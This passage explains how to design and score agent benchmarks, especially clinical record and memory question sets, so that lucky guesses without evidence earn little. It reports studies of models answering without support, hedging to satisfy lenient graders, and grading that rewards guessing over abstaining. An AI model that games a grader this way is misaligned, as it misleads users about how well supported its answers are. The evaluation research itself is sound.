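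Brilli and Georgila's other test complements a question-only run by hiding the names and keeping the evidence. They also applied it to existing biology benchmarks. On a task that gave the model little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, hiding the names reduced accuracy from 74.2% to 8.2%, about the level of chance. When the questions supplied the DNA or protein sequences needed to answer them, accuracy did not fall.

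On 96 questions about scientific papers, they varied how much of the supporting passage the model could read.

| Words removed from the passage | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 33% | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| 66% | 86.5% | 77.1% |
| All | 53.1% | 39.6% |

The names made no difference when the passage was complete, but mattered more as more of it was removed. However, a name can be useful for reasons other than memory. In another task, it was the key for looking up a database entry. Similarly, an agent can't search for patient 204's potassium results if the question hides the patient's identity.

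### From a baseline to an agent's actual guesses

A baseline estimates how many answers an agent could get right without evidence, but not which ones. Suppose a coin-flipping agent answers 70 yes/no questions after failed searches, and a question-only run flips coins on the same 70. Each gets about 35 right, but they overlap on only about 17 or 18. An agent may have guessed correctly on a question the baseline got wrong, or used the records to answer one the baseline got right.

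The model's stated confidence doesn't identify the guesses either. Jain and Vedam's figures imply that Qwen-3 8B's average confidence in its wrong answers without search results was between 58% and 87%. In Brilli and Georgila's study, average confidence was 72% with the names alone and 71% when the questions contained false names, although accuracy fell from 84% to 20%.

Comparing the runs on the same questions can still tell us about a group of questions. In the invented benchmark of 500 hospital questions, the agent found no gold record for 120 questions and answered 42 of them correctly. If the question-only run gets about 40 of those 120 right, answering without evidence is enough to explain the agent's score. If it gets only 15, the agent probably found useful evidence outside the gold list or guesses differently after searching. The comparison should use the question-only score on those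 120 questions, not on the whole benchmark.

A failed search can change how a model guesses. On existence questions like the warfarin one, where the true answer at zero recall is always "yes", a model told to pick randomly gets 50% right. An agent that has just seen an empty result list may say "yes", and so be right, only 10% of the time. The random baseline would then overstate the agent's chance success by 40 points. It would understate the agent's chance success on questions where the answer is usually "no".

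Irrelevant results can also affect the answer. When Brilli and Georgila gave the model another pair's dossier, it did worse than with no dossier. Researchers can test for this by keeping the search tool but making it return an empty list or irrelevant records. The agent's search then fails on every question, and researchers can compare its score directly with its zero-recall accuracy in the main run.

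## Designing and scoring yes/no questions so that guessing earns little

Baselines show how much an agent could gain by guessing on existing questions. Designers of a new benchmark can reduce that gain by writing the questions differently, and evaluators of an existing one can choose a scoring rule that gives guesses zero points on average.

### Balancing "yes" and "no"

If half of the true answers are "yes", an agent without evidence will be right about 50% of the time, whichever answer it favours. Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues (2026) designed a test this way in *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics*, where an agent has to detect faults in sound recordings from inside a car. Of the 50 recordings, 25 are faulty, so an agent that calls every recording clean scores 50%.

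"Yes" and "no" answers have to be balanced within each category of question as well as in total. The hospital benchmark in the earlier example had 100 "yes" answers and 150 "no" answers across five templates, and an agent that gave the more common answer for each template scored 76%. If the designers added 50 questions from template 5, all with the answer "yes", the total would be balanced at 150 each. But template 5 would then have 90 "yes" and 10 "no" answers, and the same strategy would score 80%.

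Evaluators can balance each template by filling it with different patients, half for whom the answer is "yes" and half for whom it is "no". This is better than deleting questions until every template is balanced, which would leave only 120 of the original 250. If a condition is too rare to provide enough "yes" patients, evaluators can keep the uneven questions and give the two answers equal weight in the score.

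At zero recall, balancing yes and no answers helps with questions like the potassium one but not with existence questions like the warfarin one, because the true answer in those cases is always "yes".

One objection to balancing is that real base rates are skewed. Suppose an agent correctly answers 90% of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and 90% of those whose true answer is "no". On a balanced benchmark, 90% of its "yes" answers are correct. But if only 50 of 1,000 patients have a complication, the agent finds 45 of them and wrongly says "yes" for 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 "yes" answers, or 32%, are then correct. If a benchmark reports accuracy separately for "yes" questions and "no" questions, a hospital can repeat this calculation with its own base rate.

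### Asking for the detail behind the answer

Open questions are harder to guess, but a benchmark without yes/no questions would leave out some of what doctors ask. Designers can keep the yes/no question and also ask for a detail: "Did patient 204's potassium stay below 5.5 mmol/L throughout the March admission? Give the highest reading and its date." If an agent without the records has a 50% chance of correctly guessing "no" and then a 5% chance of naming the right reading, it gets both right 2.5% of the time.

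A question should require a supporting detail whether the answer is yes or no. If it asks for a date only when the potassium went too high, an agent can guess "yes, it stayed below the limit" without giving a date. Questions about whether a record exists have the same weakness, because an agent that says there was no warfarin order has no date to give. Designers could ask for something the agent would learn by searching in the right place, such as the number of medication orders in March. They could also ask the agent to name the records it used, and check both the answer and the records with a joint score.

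In Hildenbrand and colleagues' test, an agent without fault-detection tools correctly identified a recording as faulty in all ten runs. Its average F1 was 0.65 when it had to name the types of fault in the recording, and its F1 was 0.26 when it also had to give the time of each fault. An agent with the tools and the right detection thresholds scored perfectly on all three tasks, so the yes/no question alone would not have separated the two agents.

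Two items in Zhu and colleagues' checklist are that reference answers should be complex enough to prevent guessing, and that an agent shouldn't be able to pass by listing every possible answer. The second matters for yes/no questions if the grader only checks whether the reply contains the right word, because the reply "yes or no" would always pass.

Asking for a value doesn't always prevent guessing, as the p-values and plot labels in CORE-Bench showed. It can also lead to correct answers being marked wrong. Mohl and colleagues found that CORE-Bench doesn't specify how many significant digits an answer needs, so some correct numbers fail, and that it rejects "light blue" when the reference answer is "blue". Questions that ask for values should therefore state the format and the tolerance.

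### Pairing each question with one whose answer is reversed

Another method is to write two nearly identical questions with opposite answers and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that flips a coin for each question succeeds on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs. An agent that always gives the same answer gets one question right in every pair, so it scores 0%.

There are several ways to reverse the answer to the potassium question:

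- **Change the record.** In a copy of the chart, the designers replace the 5.9 reading with 5.1. The wording stays the same, but the answer is now "yes".
- **Change the condition.** The second question asks whether the potassium stayed below 6.0.
- **Change the wording.** The second question asks whether the potassium ever reached 5.5.

*VB* (2026), a benchmark about what is visible in images, changes the image in some versions of a question and the text in others.

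Changing the chart can expose guesses that changing the question's wording misses. Suppose an agent never finds the lab results, but assumes that the potassium stayed below 5.5 and answers every question on that basis. If the correct answer differs between two versions of the chart, the agent still says "yes" for both and fails the pair. But if only the wording is reversed, it answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, and gets both right whenever its assumption is true.

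| Agent without evidence | Pairs correct, changed record | Pairs correct, changed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "no" | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each question | 25% | 25% |
| Makes one assumption and sticks to it, right half the time | 0% | 50% |

Changing the wording therefore exposes a bias towards one answer, but it doesn't expose a consistent guess about the facts. If the condition changes instead, the stricter limit always gets the "no", so an agent that sees both questions can work out the answers without the chart. The agent should receive the two questions in separate sessions.

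More generally, if an agent without evidence says "yes" with probability s, independently each time, it gets s(1 − s) of the changed-record pairs right. This is 25% for a coin flipper and less for any other value of s, so a pair score below 25% doesn't prove that an agent has no information. Hildenbrand and colleagues asked the same question about a faulty recording and a clean one, ten times each. The agent without tools was right ten times on the faulty recording and twice on the clean one, an average of 60%. They did not score the runs in pairs, but matching them at random would give a pair score of 1.0 × 0.2 = 20%. The agent said "faulty" in 18 of the 20 runs, and guessing at that rate would give only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. The agent may have had some information, but 20 runs are too few to tell, because two "clean" answers placed at random among them would both land on the clean recording 24%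 of the time.

Pairing has drawbacks. It needs two questions for each result, and an agent with good evidence for one question gets no credit if it answers the other incorrectly. An agent that finds the records for 80% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest scores 90% on single questions but 81% on pairs, assuming that its searches fail independently. Changing a record is also difficult in a real chart. If a doctor's discharge summary says that the potassium peaked at 5.9, the designers have to change the summary too.

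### An experiment with two hidden completions

Synthetic data make it easy to build pairs that look identical until the agent checks the evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave language models small tables about five candidates and asked whether exactly one qualified. In one type of task, a candidate qualified only if every required field was "yes". One field that could affect the answer was missing, and the instructions defined missing as unknown, not "no". The model could look up the value with one tool call, then had to name the only qualifying candidate or reply that the evidence did not establish one.

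Each table had two hidden completions. The correct answer was the candidate's name under the completion that left a single qualifying candidate, and "not established" under the one that left no unique candidate. A model that didn't look up the missing value was given the same text in both cases. If it named the candidate, its answer was right under the first completion and wrong under the second.

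A program identified these unsupported answers without using the missing field's actual value, by trying every permitted value in that field. It flagged a response when the correct answer depended on the value and the model gave one of the possible answers without looking the value up.

In one experiment, the model Qwen3-32B answered 64 questions for which it needed the missing value.

| Type of answer | Number | Correct |
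|---|---|---|
| Supported | 43 | 43 |
| Unsupported | 21 | 11 |
| Total | 64 | 54 |

Accuracy was 84%, but only 67% of the answers had support, and about one in five of the correct answers was lucky. The 21 unsupported answers split almost evenly, with 11 lucky and 10 wrong, because of how the experiment was designed. In a benchmark where the missing value usually made the model's guess correct, most of them would have been correct, and the accuracy score would not have shown that they lacked support.

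The program then looked up the missing value for each of the 21 flagged answers and gave it to the model. The model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been correct by luck, which now had support. Bronder later tested whether the corrections came from the new information or just from having an extra turn. In 33 new cases, the model withdrew its answer whenever the looked-up value contradicted it, but never when the tool returned no information.

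The experiment is too narrow to show how common lucky answers are elsewhere. It used two kinds of synthetic task and two fixed model setups running on local hardware. All the unsupported answers came from the Qwen setup, which produced 33 in a larger run of 512 responses. The Gemma 4 setup looked up the missing value in all 512 of its responses. Of the 31 table templates that led Qwen to an unsupported answer, 29 did so with only one of two random seeds. The method also requires knowing which missing values could change the answer, which is simple for a table of five candidates but much harder for a chart with 9,000 records.

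### Correcting the score for guessing

When the questions already exist, evaluators can adjust the score instead. Suppose an agent knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right. Its accuracy is A = K + (1 − K)c. Solving for K gives the standard correction for guessing:

K = (A − c) ÷ (1 − c)

In the invented benchmark of 500 hospital questions, correcting for chance removes the agent's apparent advantage on yes/no questions. It answered 78% of the yes/no questions correctly, compared with 57% of the others. With c = 0.5, the corrected yes/no score is (0.776 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 55%, slightly below the 57%.

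The correction fails if c is wrong. Suppose 70% of the true answers are "no" and an agent always says "no". Its accuracy is 70%, and its corrected score with c = 0.5 is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 40%, although the agent knows nothing. The corrected score is 0 if c is instead set to 0.7, the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The baselines described earlier can supply c.

Three other measures use the agent's pattern of answers instead of a fixed c. One is balanced accuracy, the average of the agent's accuracy on questions whose true answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose true answer is "no". An agent that always answers "no" scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

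Cohen's kappa applies the correction for guessing with a c that accounts for the agent's bias. The formula for c is the earlier one for the guess rate, p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s), but p and s now cover all the questions, not only those the agent answered without the records. For the agent that always says "no", c is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which equals its accuracy, so kappa is 0.

The Matthews correlation measures how closely the agent's answers follow the true answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 when every answer is wrong. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and incorrect "yes" answers, and TN and FN the numbers of correct and incorrect "no" answers. Then the correlation is

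(TP·TN − FP·FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An agent that never says "yes" makes the denominator zero, so the correlation is undefined, although software often reports it as 0.

The table compares five agents on 100 questions, 30 of which have the answer "yes". The last two agents find the evidence for 60% of the "yes" questions and 60% of the "no" questions, and they always answer those correctly.

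| Agent | Accuracy | Corrected, c = 0.5 | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 70% | 40% | 50% | 0 | undefined |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Says "no" at random 70% of the time | 58% | 16% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence for 60%, otherwise "no" | 88% | 76% | 80% | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Evidence for 60%, otherwise coin flip | 80% | 60% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

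Balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation all give the guessing agents no credit. The last two agents have evidence for the same share of questions, but only balanced accuracy gives them the same score. Correcting their score of 80% with c = 0.5 gives (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 60%, which is exactly that share. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are higher for the agent whose default answer is the common one. They also vary with the base rate, which makes them awkward for comparing results across benchmarks. If half of the true answers were "yes", for example, both would be 0.60 for the last agent.

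Balanced accuracy requires some questions whose true answer is yes and some whose true answer is no, so evaluators can't calculate it for existence questions at zero recall. It can also be unreliable when one answer is rare, because a few questions then determine half of the score.

These measures also remove only the average gain from guessing, so luck still affects the score of any single run. The last agent in the table guesses at random on 40 questions and gets 20 right on average, but the number typically varies by about 3 from one run to the next, which becomes about 6 percentage points after the correction. The correction also gives only an estimate of how many of the agent's 80 correct answers were lucky (20), not which ones, so a doctor who reads one of those answers cannot tell from the corrected average whether to trust it.

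### Penalising wrong answers

Corrections change the score after the agent has answered. A penalty for wrong answers gives the agent a reason not to guess in the first place. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and an abstention earns 0. If an agent has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) on average. This is above zero only if

q > k ÷ (1 + k)

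| Penalty k | Answering pays above | Coin flip, average score | Always "no" when 70% of answers are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −4.0 | −2.0 |

With a penalty of k = 1, a coin flipper scores zero on average. If the agent never abstains, its score is the same as the correction for guessing with c = 0.5, so an agent that always says "no" again gets 0.4. The penalty would have to be above 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, for that agent to score below zero. On balanced questions, any penalty above 1 is enough.

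Evaluators can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. If a wrong answer earns 0, an abstention has to earn more than a guess would on average. VB gives 0.25 for an abstention, 0 for a wrong answer and the model's stated confidence for a correct one. A model that flips a coin between two answers and claims 100% confidence would earn 0.5 on average, twice what it would earn by abstaining.

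Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. They argue that such grading encourages models to make things up. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unsure the model is. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains, and developers who select models by their scores will favour the guesser. They also point out that search doesn't remove this incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

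They propose stating the penalty in the question, as some exams do, so that the model knows when to answer. The 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models from 2025. It also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated penalty, this method lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it even though it made the models more reliable. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

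### Whether models respond to the penalty

A stated penalty helps only if the model can judge its chance of being right and acts on that judgement. The four models in the follow-up abstained more often as the penalty rose, but still answered too many questions. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may respond to the wording of the instruction rather than to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Moon told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising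 the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The model answered every question and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Moon adjusted these estimates using questions with known answers, and a program then kept only the answers whose adjusted estimate was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the program kept 46% of the answers, of which 71% were correct. Models that used the extra line in the prompt to decide for themselves answered only 7% of the questions, with 82% accuracy. This filtering depends on suitable calibration data. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and applied them to a harder set at a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than always abstaining.

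The follow-up paper acknowledges that users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers. So an evaluator who wants to measure how a product behaves in ordinary use has a reason not to state the penalty.

### The reliability score in EHRSQL 2024

EHRSQL 2024, the source of the FHIR-AgentBench questions, was a competition that penalised wrong answers. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, describe the rules and results. Each system had to translate a question into a database query or abstain. Of the 1,167 test questions, 233 were unanswerable, for example because they asked about a column that the database doesn't have. The reliability score, which comes from *TrustSQL* (2024), works as follows:

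| | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 1 | – |
| Wrong query | −c | −c (any query) |
| Abstention | 0 | 1 |

Here c is the penalty, and the final score is the average over all questions, written as a percentage. The organisers calculated it with penalties of 0, 10 and N, where N is the number of test questions, and used the penalty of 10 for the main ranking. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 lowers the score by ten times the share of wrong answers, so readers can work out how many mistakes each team made from the published scores.

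| Team | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = N | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | −711.8 | 8 |
| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | −1,427.9 | 15 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | −2,831.1 | 29 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2 | 36.1 | −1,946.8 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | about −84,900 | 849 |
| Always abstain | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

Always abstaining scores 20% because a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. With a penalty of 10, seven of the eight teams beat that baseline. With a penalty of N, none did, because one mistake outweighs all the correct answers in the test combined. The choice of penalty also changes the ranking. AIRI NLP answered more questions correctly than Saama Technologies but made 9 more mistakes, so it ranks higher with a penalty of 10 and lower with a penalty of N. No single penalty is correct, but a hospital could set one according to how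 much harm a wrong answer would do.

In this competition, a question can be answerable even when no records match it. If the database lists medication orders and patient 204 has none for warfarin, the correct answer to "Does patient 204 have a warfarin order?" is "no", and abstaining earns 0 rather than 1.

The reliability score counts a query as correct if it returns the same answer as the reference query, regardless of how the system reached that answer. A query that searches the wrong table and finds nothing would therefore earn a full point whenever the true result is also empty.

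### Separating caution from knowledge

A penalty for wrong answers rewards caution as well as knowledge. Suppose two agents each find the evidence for 60 of 100 yes/no questions. One flips a coin on the other 40, and the other declines to answer them. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the first scores 80 − 3 × 20 = 20 points on average and the second scores 60, although both know the same amount. This may be the right ranking for a hospital choosing between them, but it can't be used to tell which agent searches better. Reporting the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers shows where the difference comes from.

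Another approach is to combine separate scores for answering and abstaining. *RevisitQA* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions about short videos, contains some questions that the model should answer and others on which it should abstain. Its main score is the harmonic mean of the model's success rates on the two groups, so a model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0. A model that responds at random can still score 26.8%, the benchmark's chance level, which corresponds to three possible answers plus abstention. With only "yes", "no" and abstention, a model could score 34% by abstaining at random on 41% of the questions and flipping a coin on the rest.

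*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a penalty of 4 to compare three commercial products that answer questions from a customer's documents. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 factual questions, three times each. None of the documents contained the answer to 18 of the questions, and any answer to those lost 4 points, even if it was correct.

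| Product | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with ordinary penalty | Score with the rule for missing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The Gemini product had the highest accuracy, but the penalty moved the OpenAI product into first place. The CustomGPT.ai product declined to answer most often and came last on both scores. In pilot runs, a third of its failures were abstentions on questions whose answer was in the text it had retrieved. The products' rates of declining are not directly comparable, because only the other two had instructions to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

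On the 18 questions without a supporting document, the Gemini product attempted an answer in 53 of 54 trials and was right 33 times, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. Scoring with an ordinary penalty would have given full credit for those 33 answers. Do Rosario and colleagues could count them as unsupported only because they had checked beforehand that the documents did not contain the answers.

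## Reporting precision, recall and joint scores beside the answer

Researchers can report retrieval precision and recall next to answer correctness to show whether an agent had the records when it gave a correct answer. Harder questions and penalties don't show this, although they reduce the benefit of guessing. Researchers can also add a joint score, which counts an answer only if it is correct and the agent retrieved or cited the right records.

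### Why one retrieval score isn't enough

Recall measures how much of the needed evidence reached the answering model. In *AuthTrace* (2026), a benchmark of questions about one author's writings, low evidence recall means that the model didn't receive enough support, even if the rest of the retrieved text was relevant. If the answers are correct anyway, the questions may not need the evidence. *Streaming Memory Benchmark* reports large gaps between retrieval and answer accuracy in converted versions of older benchmarks, and recommends treating such gaps as a warning sign.

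A gap between answer accuracy and evidence retrieval can also arise when part of the listed evidence is enough to answer a question. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory system called NEMORI on questions about long conversations. NEMORI retrieved material covering all the listed evidence for 68.8% of the questions and answered about 93% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 80.7%, which implies that it also answered roughly 54% of the other questions correctly. It probably had enough evidence for some of these.

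Recall doesn't drop when an agent fetches irrelevant records, so precision is needed to detect one that fetches everything. In DyadMem, Tao and colleagues had models choose the relevant entries from a bank of correct memories. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B had similar recall, finding 51% and 48% of the gold memories, but their precision was 4% and 65% respectively.

Flynt (2026), in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval*, found the same pattern in commercial and open-source memory systems. Several had a mean recall of 0.99 or 1.00 and a precision of 0.06. In one case, the Mem0 system returned 18 memories, only one of which was relevant, and missed the other memory it needed. Only Flynt's own system had perfect scores.

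An agent can include too much in its answer as well as in its search. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked who won the 1994 World Cup and replies "Brazil and Italy". A lenient judge might accept this reply because it contains the right answer. Gupta and colleagues put such replies in a separate category for hedging and don't count them as fully correct.

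### How a joint score works

For each question, let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let e be 1 if the agent's records meet the benchmark's evidence rule, for example that it retrieved every gold record, and 0 if they don't. Over N questions, the joint score is

J = (1 ÷ N) · Σ c · e

Researchers have to calculate the joint score question by question. If an agent answers 60% of the questions correctly and has the right records for 60%, its joint score could be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets of questions overlap.

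In the earlier formula for overall correctness, A = r·a + (1 − r)·g, the joint score J is the first term, r·a. A − J is therefore (1 − r)·g, the share of all questions that the agent answered correctly without the records.

A joint score still counts lucky guesses when the agent has retrieved the right records. Suppose an agent retrieves the right records for 80% of its yes/no questions but can't interpret them, so it flips a coin to choose each answer. Its joint score will be 40% on average. On balanced yes/no questions, the chance level of a joint score is half the share of questions for which the agent has the right records.

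Joint scores predate AI agents. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced 185,445 claims for systems to check against Wikipedia. A system has to label each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" and, for the first two labels, return the sentences that justify its choice. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A complete set of evidence has one sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County and another giving the county's rank by population.

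The best system in the FEVER paper labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. That 19-point drop means more than a third of its correct labels lacked correct evidence. The three labels are equally common, so random guessing would get 33% right if evidence weren't required.

HotpotQA, also from 2018, gives partial credit. It multiplies the precision of the answer by the precision of the supporting sentences, does the same for recall, and combines the two products into a joint F1. A correct answer with all the supporting sentences and an equal number of irrelevant ones has a joint precision of 0.5 and a joint recall of 1, for a joint F1 of 0.67. A correct guess with no supporting sentences scores 0. KILT, a 2021 collection of existing datasets matched to one copy of Wikipedia, is stricter and credits an answer only if the system ranks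 a complete set of the gold pages first.

Some newer benchmarks add further conditions. *LitTraceQA* (2026), which has questions about scientific papers, requires the right paper, the right evidence within it and the right answer. *EVIDENT* (2026), a test of agents that operate software through its graphical interface, reports three rates:

- the share of tasks with a successful answer
- the share in which the agent also saw the required evidence
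- the share in which that evidence also supports the main claims in the answer

The drop from the first rate to the second measures how often agents answer correctly without the evidence. The drop from the second to the third includes cases where an agent saw patient 204's reading of 5.9 and correctly answered "no", but added that the potassium had peaked at 6.3.

### Witnessed accuracy in MemDerive

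In *MemDerive*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a joint score into a benchmark for agent memory. The benchmark has 1,503 questions about 4,692 events in ten invented histories covering business travel, shopping and degree planning. They consider a correct answer alone weak evidence, because an agent can guess a yes/no answer or an empty set, or reach the right total by coincidence.

No single event states the answer. In one simplified example, the question is how many of Vera's 2026 business trips go outside her home country. The history has eleven events, and the answer, two, depends on nine of them:

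- four records of which country a city is in
- one record of the city where Vera works
- three current hotel bookings, one for each trip
- one travel record that lists the three trips and states that there were no others

The other two events are a cancelled booking and a chat message about Vera being abroad a lot.

Gao and colleagues define a witness as a minimal set of events from which the answer can be derived. Some questions have several witnesses, because more than one event can establish the same fact. An answer counts toward witnessed accuracy if it is correct and its citation precision and recall are both at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the agent's citations that contribute to any valid derivation. Recall is the share of a witness's events that the agent cites, measured against whichever witness gives the highest figure, so an agent isn't penalized for using a different valid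 derivation.

Suppose four agents all answer "two" to the question about Vera.

| Events cited | Precision | Recall | Witnessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat message | 0 | 0 | no |
| The travel record and one current booking | 1.00 | 2 ÷ 9 = 0.22 | no |
| The travel record, Vera's city and all three current bookings | 1.00 | 5 ÷ 9 = 0.56 | yes |
| All eleven events | 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82 | 1.00 | yes |

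The agent in the third row gets credit even though its citations don't establish which country any of the cities is in. Gao and colleagues chose not to require a complete list of citations, so an answer with gaps like this can still get credit. Citing everything works here only because the example is small. A full history has about 470 events and a witness has 4.4 on average, so citing everything would usually give a precision of around 1%.

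Gao and colleagues also invented every recognisable person, place, product and currency. A model can't have learned in training that the city of Ashfell is in Corvia, because neither exists. This prevents a model from answering from memory, but it can still guess correctly. Vera made three trips, so the answer must be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and a random guess among these has a 25% chance of being right.

They tested four memory systems and two simpler search methods, all with GPT-5.6 Sol writing the answers.

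| What supplied the evidence | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| The weakest of the four memory systems | 30.4% |
| Mem0, the strongest memory system | 48.3% |
| BM25 keyword search | 58.3% |
| The whole history | 79.8% |
| Only the supporting events | 96.0% |

The systems ranked in the same order on witnessed accuracy as on answer accuracy, so lucky answers don't explain why the memory systems trail keyword search. The gap between a system's two scores shows how many of its correct answers lacked support, which can't be read from the ranking alone.

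Gao and colleagues also included a closed-book condition, in which the model receives no history. One floor for comparison is the 12.6% answer accuracy that a system would get by always answering "unknown", which is the right answer to 190 of the 1,503 questions.

Witnessed accuracy shows that support is missing but not why. To find out, Gao and colleagues asked the systems separately about the intermediate facts behind their wrong answers. For 61% to 85% of the memory systems' wrong answers, the system could supply at least one missing fact when asked about it directly. It had stored the fact but hadn't retrieved it for the original question.

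### How much the evidence requirement changes results

Besides the rate of unsupported correct answers, Tao and colleagues report grounded accuracy for DyadMem. This is the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with support from the memories it worked from. The table shows six of the 20 models.

| Model | Correct | Grounded accuracy | Correct answers without support | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
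| Kimi-K3 | 74.9% | 69.3% | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.4% | 63.8% | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 69.3% | 66.0% | 4.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.6% | 46.4% | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.9% | 51.2% | 6.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 42.4% | 40.7% | 4.0% | 42.1% |

The models rank differently when correct answers must also be supported. GPT-OSS-120B's answer accuracy is 7 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-397B's, but its grounded accuracy is 5 points lower. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro also overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol.

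The rate of unsupported correct answers should not replace grounded accuracy, because it covers only the questions that a model got right. Gemini-3.1-Pro has the best rate, but it declined 42% of the questions and comes last in this table on grounded accuracy. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, likewise measures how much of the required evidence an agent opened on the questions it answered correctly, so an agent that answered only one question correctly but opened all the evidence for it would get a perfect score.

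*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) measures support in a different task, finding the cause of a fault in a database. In one example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier contains the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name the right table. One inspected the rates and followed them through to the revenue figure, while the other read only the dashboard and a log. Kwok and colleagues count the second agent's answer as a lucky guess because it inspected less than half the objects on the path from the fault to the dashboard.

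Seven models each attempted 64 tasks twice. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the right cause in 88 of its 128 attempts, and 13 of those 88 answers were lucky by this definition. On average, the seven models found the right cause in 48% of attempts, and 18% of a model's correct answers lacked sufficient support.

All the lucky answers came from tasks that began with an explicit failure, such as an error message. In those tasks, 75 of the 326 correct answers lacked support. When the only symptom was a wrong value, all 105 correct answers were supported. An agent can read the name of the faulty column in an error message and give the right cause without tracing it. In a further test, Kwok and colleagues made the symptoms less specific, and both accuracy and lucky answers fell.

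They also trained a Qwen3 model with a reward for inspecting the evidence behind correct answers. This raised the share of its correct answers that were supported from 83.7% to 94.6%, and its accuracy from 29.2% to 36.7%.

### When gold records and citations mislead

A correct answer with valid evidence can be marked wrong under a joint score if the gold list omits that evidence. Thorne and colleagues gave expert annotators unlimited time to find every Wikipedia sentence that could serve as evidence for a sample of claims. The regular annotators had found only 72% of those sentences. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about individual films.

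Thorne and colleagues also examined 961 claims for which their system had the wrong label or the wrong evidence. For 210 of them, the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators hadn't listed. Incomplete annotation therefore explains part of the 19-point gap between their two scores. Later, volunteers checked evidence that competing systems had submitted for 618 claims and found 308 new sets of valid evidence for claims with a "supported" or "refuted" label.

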